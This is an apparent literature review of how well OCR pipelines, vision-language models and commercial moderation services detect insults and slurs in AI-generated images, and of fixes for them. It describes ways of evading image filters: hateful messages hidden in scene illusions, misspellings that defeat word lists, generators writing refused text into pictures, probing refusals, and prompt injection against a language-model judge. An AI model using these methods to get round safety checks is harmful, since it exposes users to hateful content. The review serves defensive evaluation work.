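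These experiments used printed words. The main evidence for generated images is a user study by Kumar and colleagues, whose ToxicBench experiment provided the pipeline's detection rates. The seven volunteers were fluent in English and had experience in machine learning or computer vision. Each viewed two versions of 300 images, one from before and one from after the team retrained the generator to stop writing offensive words, and gave 600 answers in total. Of the 300 images, 100 came from prompts with offensive words, 100 from prompts with deliberately misspelled offensive words and 100 from harmless prompts.

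The volunteers marked each image from the offensive and misspelled prompts as safe or unsafe. Before the retraining, they judged 78.67% of the images from offensive prompts and 76.41% of those from misspelled prompts to be unsafe. For harmless prompts, they instead judged whether the text was readable, and found that it was in 83.43% of the images. The retraining lowered all three figures.

With 100 images of each kind, the gap of about 2 points between normal and misspelled words could easily be due to chance. So the misspellings hardly affected the volunteers' judgments, which fits the reading experiments. Kumar and colleagues did not report running the software pipeline on the misspelled images.

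How much better people did than the pipeline depends on which generator made the study's images, and neither version of the paper names it. Because the volunteers saw images from before and after retraining, it was presumably one or more of the four generators that the team retrained: SD3, DeepFloyd IF, SDXL and Infinity. The pipeline's detection rates for these range from 50% to 76%. Its rate for SD3, 76.43%, is close to both of the human figures. People flagged about 2 percentage points more than the pipeline did if the images came from SD3, and 29 points more if they came from SDXL.

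Even if we knew the generator, the percentages wouldn't be directly comparable, because they describe different sets of images. Percentages from the same set still wouldn't show how many readable insults the pipeline misses. If people flagged 79 of 100 images and the pipeline flagged 76 of the same 100, the pipeline could have missed anywhere from 3 to 24 of the images that people flagged, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Nobody has published that overlap. Kumar and colleagues show examples of readable words that the pipeline missed, but they don't count them.

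The two tasks also differ because the volunteers judged whether an image was unsafe, and they may have considered some words too mild. If the offensive words were as readable as the harmless ones, the volunteers marked about 94% of the readable offensive words as unsafe. The true share may be higher because the harmless words in the benchmark's main tests, such as "road" and "belt", are mostly shorter and probably easier to draw.

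The study also has no false positive rate for people, because the volunteers never judged whether the harmless images were safe. It therefore can't show how often they would have seen an insult that wasn't there.

### Overlapping words

Two other studies gave people and VLMs the same images, which removes the main problem with the ToxicBench comparison. The images were puzzles designed to be hard for machines.

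In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 100 eight-letter English words, such as "hardware", and split each in half. They drew "hard" in red and "ware" in green, then placed one on top of the other. They also cut up and recombined the characters of 100 Chinese idioms. Ten native readers of each language scored 100%, according to the paper. GPT-5, the best model on the English words, identified about 20% of them. No model got more than about 5% of the Chinese idioms exactly right.

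Some words were much easier for the models than others. The team tested nine models with two prompts each. The models read "keyboard" correctly in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, but "hardware" in none.

The gap between people and models is large, but the paper gives few details of the human results. Zhang and colleagues planned to publish confidence intervals and the errors people made on each item, but the paper reports only the perfect score and omits the instructions people received. The more detailed English prompt described the halves as "diagonally fused", although they were overlaid in two colours. This description may have misled some of the models.

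The picture also contained the information the models needed, but they didn't use it well. A simple program that separated the red parts from the green ones could probably recover much of both halves.

### Two messages in the same place

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed comparison. Its test, DecoyBench, has 300 images that each contain two phrases in the same place, one formed by thin, sharp outlines and the other by soft shading. In one image, the outlines read "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading reads "HAPPY HUMAN".

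Two of the ten participants read each image. They could take as long as they liked, view the screen from any distance and type more than one phrase, but the team asked them not to guess. The team also tested six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with two prompts, one asking for all the text and the other explaining the two layers and how to read each. The team presented the images to both people and models at two sizes. The table gives the share of phrases they transcribed exactly, with the range across all models and prompts.

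| Image size | Phrase | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 pixels | Outlined | 99.7% | 80.3% to 99.7% |
| 512 × 512 pixels | Shaded | 96.3% | 0% to 1.0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Outlined | 0% | 0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Shaded | 98.7% | 93.7% to 100% |

Shrinking the image erased the thin outlines and left the shading. The models could then read the phrase they had almost always missed, so they could recognise the soft letters, and their difficulty came from the sharp outlines on top. People can get a similar effect by squinting or stepping back.

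Explaining the two layers in the prompt didn't solve the problem. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite then returned two phrases for nearly every large image, but it never got the shaded one exactly right. Models sometimes read a few of the shaded letters correctly and filled in the rest with plausible ones, but more often they returned an unrelated phrase.

The human score for the large images may be slightly too high. Participants saw the images at both sizes, and the paper doesn't give the order. Someone who had already read "HAPPY HUMAN" in the small version would find it easier to spot in the large one. But participants reported none of the outlined phrases in the small images, which suggests that they followed the instruction not to guess.

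### How far the puzzles resemble ordinary images

Both studies show that some text is easy for people to read and nearly impossible for certain models, but not how often an image generator produces such text by accident. A rendering error typically damages a letter or two in a single word, while the puzzles overlay two sets of well-formed letters, which rarely happens on a T-shirt or a shop sign.

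The gap between human and machine reading is much smaller for ordinary generated text. In Hu and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 89% of the legible English text, while no model in DecoyBench read more than 1% of the shaded phrases in the large images.

Neither study tested the pipeline itself. Both used harmless phrases, ran no toxicity classifier, and had VLMs read the images directly instead of using a separate OCR program. A filter could also check each image at more than one size. A 64-pixel copy has a sixty-fourth as many pixels as a 512-pixel one, so the extra check might take little computation. The filter would still need to check the large copy, because shrinking an image erases small print.

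The results matter more for deliberate disguises, because a person can choose a design that defeats a particular model. Someone could also hide a message in the shapes of a whole scene, a related problem for moderation services. Models sometimes read text that people miss, however. İncidelen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models read and followed instructions hidden too well for people to notice.

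### Who the readers were

The direct comparisons involved few people. ToxicBench had seven volunteers and DecoyBench had ten, with only two for each image. A third reader with weaker eyesight or less patience could have changed the result for many images. The psychology experiments had a few dozen participants each, nearly all university students. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* notes that most research on jumbled letters has focused on young adults, although eyesight declines with age and word recognition may change too.

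Fluency probably also matters. A reader needs to know a word to restore it from damaged letters, so a child or someone still learning English might miss a misspelled insult that a native speaker would notice. Slang and slurs could widen this difference, because many people know only those used in their own country or generation. An operator that wants to protect a particular group would need to test readers from that group.

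The ToxicBench volunteers also knew what to look for, because the team had explained the study's purpose and the types of prompt and shown them example images. This may have made them more willing to interpret an unclear word as offensive. But advance knowledge doesn't always help people see. When Reicher told participants before each trial which two letters they would choose between, their accuracy fell by about 8%. That task measured how well people perceived a single letter in a brief flash, whereas the ToxicBench volunteers judged whether a whole image was unsafe, so their expectations could have affected them differently.

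People who see a generated image online usually aren't searching it for insults. They may scroll past a small, damaged word that the volunteers would have found, or they may notice it immediately because it is the only text in the picture. None of these studies measured how often either happens.

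## Tests of moderation services in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers assembled the pipelines and models themselves. A company that adds an image generator to its app is more likely to use a ready-made moderation service, which accepts text or pictures and returns a score for each of several kinds of harm. To stop a picture of a board with "idiot" on it, such a service has to read words in images and apply its hate or insult categories to images as well as text. Customers can check much of this in the documentation.

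### What each service covers

The table summarises what OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon state about their services.

| Service | Reading words in images | Hate and insults in images |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | No OCR step in its guide | Neither, since both categories accept only text |
| Google SafeSearch | Separate OCR feature in the same product | No such categories |
| Filters on Google's image generators | Not specified | Hate, but the "toxic" and "vulgar" filters check only the prompt |
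| Microsoft's multimodal service | OCR, if the customer turns it on | Hate |
| Amazon Rekognition | Separate text check against the customer's own word list | Hate symbols |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | First 100 words | Both |

Microsoft's multimodal service is the closest match to the basic pipeline. *Multimodal Public Preview Blog* (Shao, 2024), which announced the service, describes how it would use OCR to catch offensive language on a generated sign and refuse to display the picture. Unlike the basic pipeline, the service analyses the text together with the image, so in principle it could treat "yellow fever" differently on a hospital wall. According to Microsoft, customers choose in each request whether to use OCR, and the service reads at most 1,000 characters. It returns a severity of 0, 2, 4 or 6 for each kind of harm, and the customer decides which level to block.

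OpenAI's free moderation service also checks images, but only for sexual content, violence and self-harm. OpenAI lists hate and harassment as text-only categories, and an image submitted without text automatically scores 0 for both. A picture of the "idiot" board would therefore score 0 for harassment even if every letter were perfect. Customers can easily misread that 0 as a finding that the words are harmless. The service lists the input types behind each score, but a customer who looks only at the overall verdict won't see them. Customers can run OCR themselves and submit the extracted text, but this recreates the OCR-and-filter pipeline and its weaknesses.

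OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy only for text, even in the categories that accept images. In tests from its release in September 2024, the model scored 0.83 for harassment and 0.79 for hate, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of harmful texts that the model catches with the share of its flags that are right, across all thresholds.

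Google's SafeSearch rates images for adult, spoof, medical, violent and racy content, according to Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)*, but it has no category for insults. SafeSearch is part of Cloud Vision, which also includes the OCR that Liu and colleagues used to grade spelling. A customer could therefore use Google's products to build a pipeline that reads the text in an image and filters it, but SafeSearch alone doesn't provide one.

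According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, Imagen's hate filter checks both the prompt and the finished image, but its filters for "toxic" and "vulgar" content check only the prompt. Google Cloud lists the same division for Gemini's image generation. "Idiot" is an insult but doesn't target a group, so it probably belongs under "toxic". The toxic filter would then miss the word if the generator added it without being asked, or if the filter failed to recognise a misspelling in the prompt. A filter category called "other" also covers finished images and might catch the word, but Google doesn't specify what that category includes.

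Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers separate services for moderating pictures and words. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Content Moderation* lists hate symbols among the things that Rekognition detects in pictures, along with nudity, violence, drugs and gambling, but has no category for hateful wording. A separate feature reads the text and compares it with the customer's own list of prohibited words. As described earlier, one misread letter is enough to make an exact match fail.

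The other service, Bedrock Guardrails, has the broadest coverage of the six. According to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, its hate and insults categories both apply to images, including AI-generated ones. The service checks only text by default, so customers have to turn on image checking. The 100-word limit could matter for a generated newspaper page but not for a board.

According to Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI*, AWS says Guardrails detects harmful multimodal content with up to 88% accuracy. Accuracy usually counts correct decisions on harmless images as well. If 1 image in 100 were harmful, a filter that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. The 88% figure therefore doesn't give a detection rate or a false positive rate.

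### How OpenAI checks its own generators

OpenAI checks pictures from ChatGPT with a different system from its free moderation service, so that service's automatic zero for harassment doesn't apply to them. OpenAI describes the system as a multimodal model trained to reason about a prompt's purpose and what the company's policies allow. An earlier version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, had the same kind of check on finished pictures.

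A monitor like this receives the image itself instead of extracted text, but it may still miss an insult whose lettering is damaged. The VLMs in the OCR studies also received images, and they misread some of the text.

According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 system card*, safety models for the video generator examine material including the prompt, the output frames, the audio transcript and a written description of the scene. A description that quotes the words on a sign would help a text classifier detect an insult, but if the description mentions only that a man is holding a sign, the insult would have to be caught in the frames.

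Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *TY=>0* that commercial generators sometimes write into a picture what they refuse to write as plain text, so checks on generators still leave gaps.

### Slurs in plain view

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, tested four of the commercial services on hateful messages hidden inside ordinary scenes. They also ran a control with 62 images that displayed their messages openly, which is more useful for judging the pipeline. Of these images, 23 contained a written message, usually a slur, and the other 39 showed hate symbols.

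The tests covered six classifiers. Two of them, the Stable Diffusion filter and Q16, are open. Other researchers have used Q16 to find unsafe images in large training sets. The last two columns of the table give the results for hidden messages.

| Classifier | Plain slurs and phrases flagged (of 23) | Plain symbols flagged (of 39) | Hidden slurs and phrases flagged | Hidden symbols flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
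| OpenAI's moderation service | 1 | 1 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Google SafeSearch | 0 | 6 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft's image service | 0 | 5 | 0% | 0.9% |
| Microsoft's multimodal service | 5 | 17 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 15 | 9 | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Q16 | 16 | 33 | 20.9% | 24.5% |

The commercial services flagged between 0% and 22% of the plain written messages, and the open classifiers flagged 65% and 70%. Bad lettering can't explain the difference, because these images displayed the words directly.

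The services' documentation explains much of this result. OpenAI's service can't flag an image for hate, so its single hit must have come from another category, such as sexual content or violence. SafeSearch has no hate category either. The low scores are a good reason not to rely on these services to detect slurs in images, but they aren't evidence that the services were unable to read the slurs.

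Microsoft's results are harder to explain. Its image service caught none of the 23, although Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists hate among the harms that the service scans for. The multimodal service caught 5, although it can run OCR. It may have run with OCR turned off, or it may have given a slur a low severity because there was no sentence around it. The cut-off is also uncertain, because Qu and colleagues describe Microsoft's output as labels running from "very unlikely" to "very likely", whereas Microsoft documents numbered severity levels.

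Both open classifiers are built on CLIP, which can read text to a limited extent, and this may be why they did better on plain slurs. The Stable Diffusion filter's 65% is well above the 27% to 46% it scored on ToxicBench, where the words were only part of a busier image.

With 23 images, each one changes the hit rate by more than 4 percentage points. The multimodal service's true rate on similar images could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 44%, and the one-image difference between the two open classifiers is too small to be meaningful. The gap between the multimodal service's 5 hits and the classifiers' 15 and 16 is probably real. But the images contained no mild insults, so the control can't show how any of these services would handle "idiot".

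Qu and colleagues also asked nine VLMs whether the same images were hateful. GPT-4o labelled all 23 written messages hateful, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2 each flagged 87%, and GPT-4V flagged 83%. GPT-4o's perfect score was expected, because the team had used it to choose the messages and dropped any it didn't label hateful. The Gemini results are less affected by this selection, and they suggest that a good VLM could already recognise most plainly written slurs. Some smaller open models did much worse, and LLaVA-Next flagged only 9%.

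### Messages hidden in a scene

For the main experiment, the team combined each of the 62 messages with each of 30 descriptions of ordinary scenes, such as a forest or a desert, and generated 1,860 images. The shapes and shading of each scene were meant to form the message. A viewer may notice only the scene at first and see the message after stepping back.

Three members of the research team then judged every image in two rounds, deciding each case by majority. In the first round, they marked the original images in which they immediately saw a message. In the second, they looked at blurred and shrunken versions of the rest. By this test, 1,571 of the 1,860 images carried their message, 604 in writing and 967 as symbols.

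No classifier flagged more than Q16, which flagged 24.5% of the hidden symbols and 20.9% of the hidden writing. Q16 also flagged 17% of similar images that hid only a digit, so much of its apparent success may come from a tendency to flag strange-looking pictures.

The VLMs did worse. The team tried three yes-or-no questions, with increasingly strong hints about an illusion, and a longer prompt that led the model through the task step by step. LLaVA-Next with the longer prompt had the best results, 10.2% for writing and 9.0% for symbols. That model wrongly flagged 9% of the pictures with hidden digits, so it may not have detected the hateful messages at all.

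GPT-4o flagged 100% of the plain written messages but only 2.3% of the hidden ones. To find out why, Qu and colleagues asked the models to describe the images. GPT-4o identified the hidden writing in only 5.6% of them, and no model identified more than 9.5% of the hidden digits. Since recognizing a digit requires no judgment about what counts as hateful, the models' main difficulty was recognizing the hidden message. Blurring the images first helped several models considerably.

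The team traced part of the problem to CLIP, which several of the tested models use. When they plotted CLIP's output, images of the same scene clustered together regardless of the message they contained. The captions in CLIP's training data usually describe the obvious contents of a picture, so training did little to make it represent a second layer of content.

These models are old now, and newer ones may do better. The underlying difficulty seems to remain, though, since the 2026 models in İncidelen and colleagues' DecoyBench had much the same trouble.

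### What the annotators missed

People had trouble with the hidden messages too. Of the 604 images with readable hidden writing, the annotators missed 356 (58.9%) at first sight and recognised them only in the second round. Their agreement on the written messages was high, at 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the misses don't seem to come from one careless annotator.

The annotators missed only 19% of the readable symbols at first sight. Symbols may be easier to recognise, but the team also chose a setting that blended the written messages more deeply into the scene, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

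An ordinary viewer would probably have missed more messages than the annotators, who knew that the pictures might contain messages and which ones to look for. When a filter misses a message that nobody can read at normal size, the harm is less than one would infer from the raw detection rate, at least until someone shrinks the picture or tells others what to look for.

The 248 images whose writing the annotators saw immediately, without help, give a fairer comparison, and every system still missed most of them. None of the four commercial services flagged more than 3 of these images. The Stable Diffusion filter flagged 7%, Q16 flagged 23%, and no VLM flagged more than 17%.

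Like the DecoyBench puzzles, these hidden messages are deliberate, so Qu and colleagues' main experiment provides little evidence of how often services miss accidental errors. Its plain-text control is closer to the ordinary case but has only 23 images.

### A wider test and cases in public

*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* tests moderation tools on ordinary generated images rather than illusions. Eight people labelled 1,500 images from five open generators, with at least four votes per image. The paper compares those labels with the results from OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Rekognition and ShieldGemma, an open classifier from Google. When the tools flagged an image, they were usually right, but they missed a substantial amount of harmful material and were especially weak on hate speech and stereotypes.

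This agrees with the documentation, since OpenAI's hate category doesn't accept images, while Rekognition's covers symbols. But the prompts for hateful images could call for slurs, swastikas, burning crosses or racist caricatures, so the results don't separate hateful writing from hateful imagery. The human labels for hate are also less certain than the others. The annotators' agreement was 0.61 for hate speech and 0.85 for sexual content, on the same kind of scale as before.

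Hateful illusions were online by November 2023, before anyone ran these tests. Qu and colleagues cite a report on the misuse of AI that describes people spreading neo-Nazi symbols, an antisemitic caricature and hate slogans inside harmless-looking scenes. Such cases rarely show which filters failed, because the picture may come from an open model with no filter, and the site that hosts it may use a different check or none.

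### What outsiders can't measure

A tester who sends a prompt to a commercial generator sees a picture or a refusal, and often can't tell which safeguard determined the result. By default, Google's Imagen leaves out blocked images, so a request for four may return two. Customers can request a reason, but Google Cloud withholds the scores of some internal filters. Gemini distinguishes a refusal by the model from a block by a filter, but a tester still can't learn how close an allowed picture came to being blocked.

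This makes it risky to apply a result for one safeguard to a whole product. For example, OpenAI's free moderation service could give a score of 0 to a picture that ChatGPT would block, and an app that uses the free service could then show that picture.

Services also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns customers that they may need to adjust rules based on its scores. Qu and colleagues reported their findings to the companies, which may have changed their filters in response. HUMAN Protocol, a data-labelling project, found that SafeSearch flagged a picture of a violent encounter in 2025 but not in 2026. One picture isn't enough to tell whether the service got better or worse, but the different results are a reason to report when a test was run.

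Traffic data is the most useful information the companies have for this question. Test sets contain far more offensive pictures than most services encounter, and the testers decide how those pictures look. Converting a detection rate on such a set into a number of missed insults per day requires knowing how many people ask for insults, how often the generator misspells them and how many pictures contain text.

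Even a company with full access would need a large sample to count its misses. In the earlier example with a million images, 1,000 were offensive and the pipeline caught 910, leaving 90 among the roughly 989,000 it allowed. Reviewers checking allowed images at random would have to look at about 11,000 to find one miss. If a fifth of harmless images contained text, and the company could reliably identify images with text, reviewers would need to check about 2,100 of those. User complaints are easier to collect, but users won't report insults they requested and were happy to receive.

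## Trials of repairs and replacements

An operator whose pipeline misses readable insults can repair one of its steps, use a model that judges text and scene together, or change the generator so that it stops writing the words. Researchers have tried all three, but few of the trials show the effect on harmless images.

### Correcting the string

The smallest repair adds a step between the OCR software and the classifier. This step can be spelling normalisation, which guesses the intended word behind a damaged string, or approximate matching, which looks for listed insults that resemble the string. In the trials described earlier, edit distance helped a profanity list only slightly, while a word recogniser made BERT much more accurate on misspelled reviews. Those trials used typed text, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial on text that OCR extracted from AI-generated images.

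Both methods should work better if they take account of which letters OCR confuses. Plain edit distance puts "idiof" and "idiom" equally far from "idiot". A weighted version charges more for rarer mistakes, for example

cost(t → f) = −ln P(OCR returns "f" | the word has a "t").

If OCR returned "f" for 5% of generated t's and "m" for 0.1%, the penalties for those substitutions would be about 3.0 and 6.9. A cut-off of 5 would then match "idiof" to the insult but not "idiom". An operator could estimate these probabilities cheaply by generating thousands of pictures of harmless words and comparing the OCR output with the prompts. The estimates would include both the generator's errors and the OCR software's, but the filter has to handle both.

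The operator can also keep several OCR readings of a word instead of only the most likely one. In an invented example, the OCR software gives the last letter of "idiot" a probability of 0.40 for "f", 0.35 for "t" and 0.15 for "m". The basic pipeline passes on "idiof". If the filter drops readings that aren't words, "idiot" has a share of 0.70 and "idiom" 0.30. With toxicity scores of 0.95 and 0.05, the weighted average is 0.68, enough to exceed a threshold of 0.5. On a poster where "m" gets 0.50 and "t" only 0.10, the average is 0.20, and the poster goes through. Dropping every non-word would also discard deliberate misspellings, so the filter should score the raw string too.

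Another option is to leave the string unchanged and train the classifier on altered spellings. *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, by Wu, Ji and colleagues, does this for Chinese, where people disguise words with characters that sound the same. It trains a language model to relate the written form, sound and meaning of the original and altered text. OCR errors come from the shapes of letters, not their sounds, so an OCR pipeline would need a version based on shape.

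### Reading the picture more than once

A second OCR program can catch words that the first one misread, but only if the two make different mistakes. The pipeline caught about 76 of every 100 offensive images from SD3. If a second program also caught 76% and its misses were unrelated, the two together would catch 94. But if half of the 24 missed images are too garbled for any software to read, each program catches 86% of the 88 readable images. If their misses among those are unrelated, the two together catch about 86 of the original 100. If each program wrongly flags 1% of harmless images, the pair wrongly flags between 1% and 2%.

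The same program can also read altered copies of the picture, since shrinking the DecoyBench images let models read phrases they had almost always missed. Qu and colleagues tested shrinking, greyscale, edge detection and other treatments on their hateful illusions. The best combination was a Gaussian blur followed by histogram equalisation. The blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, which removes fine detail. The equalisation then spreads the remaining brightness values over the full range, so that a faint large pattern stands out. This combination raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70%, and that of the open classifier Q16 from 21% to 82%.

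Those rates come from hateful images alone, so a model that flagged every blurred image would also score well. This is a concern with Q16, which also flagged some illusions that hid only a digit. Blurring helps when sharp detail distracts from large letters, but it probably does little for a bent "t" on a board, because it removes detail needed to recognize the damaged letter. An operator would have to check both the original and the blurred copy.

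Qu and colleagues also trained their own classifier, this time including about 1,500 harmless illusions of digits, apples, chairs and similar things alongside the hateful ones. They held back a fifth of the images for testing. Adding a simple classifying layer to an unchanged CLIP model gave only 62% accuracy. Retraining all of CLIP together with a pair of learned prompts gave 94% accuracy and caught 95% of the hateful illusions. The published precision implies that this version wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones.

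Even that would be far too many false flags for a service where offensive images are rare, although ordinary photographs might cause fewer than illusions do. The detection rate may also overstate how well the classifier detects new messages. Only 62 messages appear in the hateful images, so a random split would put nearly every message in both the training and test sets, and the classifier could have memorised them.

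Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Safety Checker Still Safe?*, studied offensive words that were formed by ordinary objects in a scene and got past both OCR software and the Stable Diffusion filter. Their Enhanced Safety Checker processes the picture to expose the hidden text, then looks for it. The checker needs no training, so an operator could add it to an existing system quickly. Li and colleagues report that it catches the covert words along with anything the original filter detects. If it keeps all of the original's flags, though, it can't have fewer false positives.

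### Language models as judges

A larger change is to keep the OCR software but replace the toxicity classifier with a language model. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial child-safety filter of this kind. A fast image classifier and an object detector examine the picture. OCR then extracts any text, and a 7-billion-parameter language model receives the text and a list of the objects, but not the picture.

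The team compared it with two open VLMs trained for moderation, ShieldGemma-2 and LlavaGuard, on images from UnsafeBench, a public test set. For 44 of the images, the verdict depended mainly on written words. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| System | Unsafe images caught (of 25) | Safe images wrongly flagged (of 19) | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny | 25 | 8 | 0.12 seconds |
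| ShieldGemma-2 | 21 | 14 | 1.14 seconds |
| LlavaGuard | 14 | 7 | 4.14 seconds |

On these images, the OCR-based system caught the most and was by far the fastest, but it wrongly flagged 42% of the safe ones. The safe images came from the test set's sexual category and were probably hard to judge, since all the systems wrongly flagged only about 1% of a separate set of pictures without people.

Panchal and colleagues work for the company that sells KidsNanny, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. A perfect score on 25 unsafe images is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 86%. The figures for ShieldGemma-2 also contradict each other, because they imply that it missed 93 unsafe images in a subset of 257 that combined text with visual content, but only 44 in the full set of 1,054 that includes this subset. The test covered only sexual material and did not specifically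 target misspellings or malformed letters. Still, it suggests that replacing OCR with a VLM won't automatically improve the handling of written words.

A VLM can at least use the scene, which an OCR string leaves out. *Hate in Plain Sight* gives some idea of how much the choice of model matters. The open model Qwen-VL flagged 74% of the plainly written slurs, while CogVLM, also open, flagged 35%.

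It may be best to give the VLM both the picture and the extracted text. *HazardArena* (2026) tested a similar setup, in which a VLM judges whether a robot's task is dangerous. A 7-billion-parameter judge wrongly flagged 30% of safe cases when given only text, and 15% when also given the picture. For a 32-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 25% and 14%. The picture alone gave unreliable verdicts. The text in that test described a task and wasn't writing on a sign, so the size of the gain may not carry over. However, a VLM judging the words "yellow fever" on a hospital wall would also need both the text and the picture.

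The judges in *HazardArena* took 1.2 to 3.0 seconds per query, depending on their size, which is tolerable for a user who has already waited several seconds for a picture. The computing required is a bigger obstacle. People make 4 billion images each week with OpenAI's tools. Checking them all at ShieldGemma-2's speed in the KidsNanny test would occupy about 7,500 graphics cards around the clock, compared with about 800 at KidsNanny's speed. The ratio is more useful than the totals because those tests processed one image at a time on a consumer card, while a large service would process many together.

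A language model may also follow an instruction that appears in the text it is checking, a risk that doesn't arise with a classifier like Detoxify, which can only return scores. Panchal and colleagues list this risk among the things they still have to test.

### Swapping the word during generation

A service can intervene while the model is generating an image instead of checking the finished picture. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) found that a tiny part of a diffusion model determines which words appear in the picture.

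Researchers searched the attention layers, where the model combines the prompt with the emerging image, for those that control the wording in a picture. They ran the model on one prompt, such as a sign with the word "stop", and stored what each layer had computed from the text. Then they ran it on a prompt with a different word and overwrote one layer's values with the stored ones. If the picture then showed the word "stop", that layer controlled the wording. This was true of one of 24 layers in SD3, one of 22 in DeepFloyd IF, and three of 70 in SDXL. These layers hold between 0.2% and 0.6% of each model's parameters. Changing the description of the scene in the stored values left the scene unchanged, so most of the prompt has no effect through these layers.

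This allows a service to replace offensive words without changing much else in the picture. When the service finds an offensive word in a prompt, a language model suggests a harmless replacement. Only the text-writing layers receive the new prompt, so the man, the board and the street stay much as they were. Staniszewski and colleagues tried this on 400 prompts that each contained a harmful word, then ran OCR and a toxicity classifier on the pictures. With SD3, the average toxicity score was 0.018, compared with 0.407 when they told the model in a separate "negative" prompt to avoid the word, and 0.571 with Safe Diffusion, a method for steering generators away from harmful scenes.

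Giving the harmless prompt to the whole model worked just as well, with a score of 0.015, but the more elaborate method changes the rest of the picture less. Its pictures scored 0.70 for structural similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.51 for the simpler method.

Both kinds of swap depend on recognising the word in the prompt. A misspelling that the prompt check misses reaches the generator unchanged, and neither kind catches a word the generator adds on its own.

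Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, give another reason for altering a picture instead of blocking it. Someone probing the filter can learn from a refusal that they have hit its boundary, then adjust the prompt until a picture appears. The paper's system compares a prompt with whole groups of harmful and harmless prompts, then finds and edits only the part of the picture that matches a harmful concept. It deals with visual content such as nudity, but a service that blurs or replaces a word would also reveal less than one that refuses. After a false positive, the user would lose one word instead of the whole picture.

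### Training the generator to stop

Kumar and colleagues went further and changed the model's weights, so that the safeguard needs no separate program. They call their method NSFW-Intervention, after the abbreviation for "not safe for work". It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 suggests a harmless partner for each offensive word, close to it in both meaning and spelling. A partner for "idiot" might be "idiom".
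2. The generator draws a picture from a prompt with the offensive word. Staniszewski and colleagues' editing method then redraws it with the harmless partner, which gives two pictures that are nearly identical except for the word.
3. The training program adds a random amount of noise to the offensive picture.
4. The model receives the noisy picture and the offensive prompt, and predicts a clean picture.
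5. The program compares this prediction with the harmless picture and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

For each pair, training minimises

*L* = ‖*w*(*t*) · (*f*(*I*₁(*t*), *t*, *φ*(*x*)) − *I*₂)‖².

*x* is the offensive prompt and *φ*(*x*) is the text encoder's version of it. *I*₁(*t*) is the offensive picture with noise at level *t*, *f* is the model's prediction, and *I*₂ is the harmless picture. *w*(*t*) makes some noise levels count more than others. Kumar and colleagues write that this weight rises as the picture becomes clearer, but the curve they specify peaks at medium noise and falls towards zero at both ends.

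The program uses LoRA to adjust only the text-writing layers. LoRA leaves a layer's original table of numbers *W* unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*, so the layer uses *W* + *BA*. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, thin tables 8 numbers wide would need 16,000 trained numbers instead of a million. According to the earlier version of the paper, training took 33 hours for SD3 on two A100 graphics cards and 45 hours for SDXL.

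Every training prompt contains an offensive word, and the harmless prompts play no part in the loss, so nothing in the formula keeps the model drawing harmless words correctly. Training could therefore reduce the loss partly by making the model worse at drawing any requested text. Adding harmless prompts with their correct pictures might help, but the team reports no such trial. Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues reduced a similar problem in Detoxify by adding altered harmless text to its training data.

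### The damage to harmless words

Kumar and colleagues compared their method with three older ones. AURA, designed for language models, identifies artificial neurons that respond more strongly to toxic text than to other text, and reduces each one's output according to how well it separates the two. Safe-CLIP retrains a text encoder so that an unsafe prompt produces nearly the same numbers as a safe one. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) retrains the image model to avoid a named concept.

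The table shows how many more edits it took to turn the OCR output into the requested word after each treatment. A good treatment would have a low number for harmless words and a high number for offensive words.

| Method | Generator | Harmless words | Offensive words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURA | SD3 | +2.20 | +2.56 |
| Safe-CLIP | SD3 | +2.65 | +2.87 |
| ESD | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | +2.10 | +3.30 |
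| NSFW-Intervention | SD3 | +2.07 | +3.63 |
| NSFW-Intervention | DeepFloyd IF | +3.78 | +4.72 |
| NSFW-Intervention | SDXL | +4.75 | +5.69 |

AURA and Safe-CLIP damaged harmless words nearly as much as offensive ones. ESD looks more selective, but it doesn't work with SD3 and had to be tested on a 2022 model that could barely render text. NSFW-Intervention has the widest gap between damage to offensive and harmless words on SD3, but on SDXL it left the harmless words an average of 7.1 character edits from the request. Deleting a word like "road" takes only four edits, so much of the harmless text must have turned into something else.

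The Safe-CLIP row may contain a mistake. The paper gives the distance for harmless words as 1.70 before and 0.95 after, with a change of 2.65. These numbers would be consistent if 0.95 were the change and 2.65 the distance afterwards. The row for offensive words has the same problem, with 1.00, 1.87 and 2.87. If the columns are swapped, Safe-CLIP changed offensive words by 1.87 edits and harmless ones by 0.95, which would make it more selective in relative terms than NSFW-Intervention. The plain edit distances suggest the opposite, with increases of 7.94 and 6.60.

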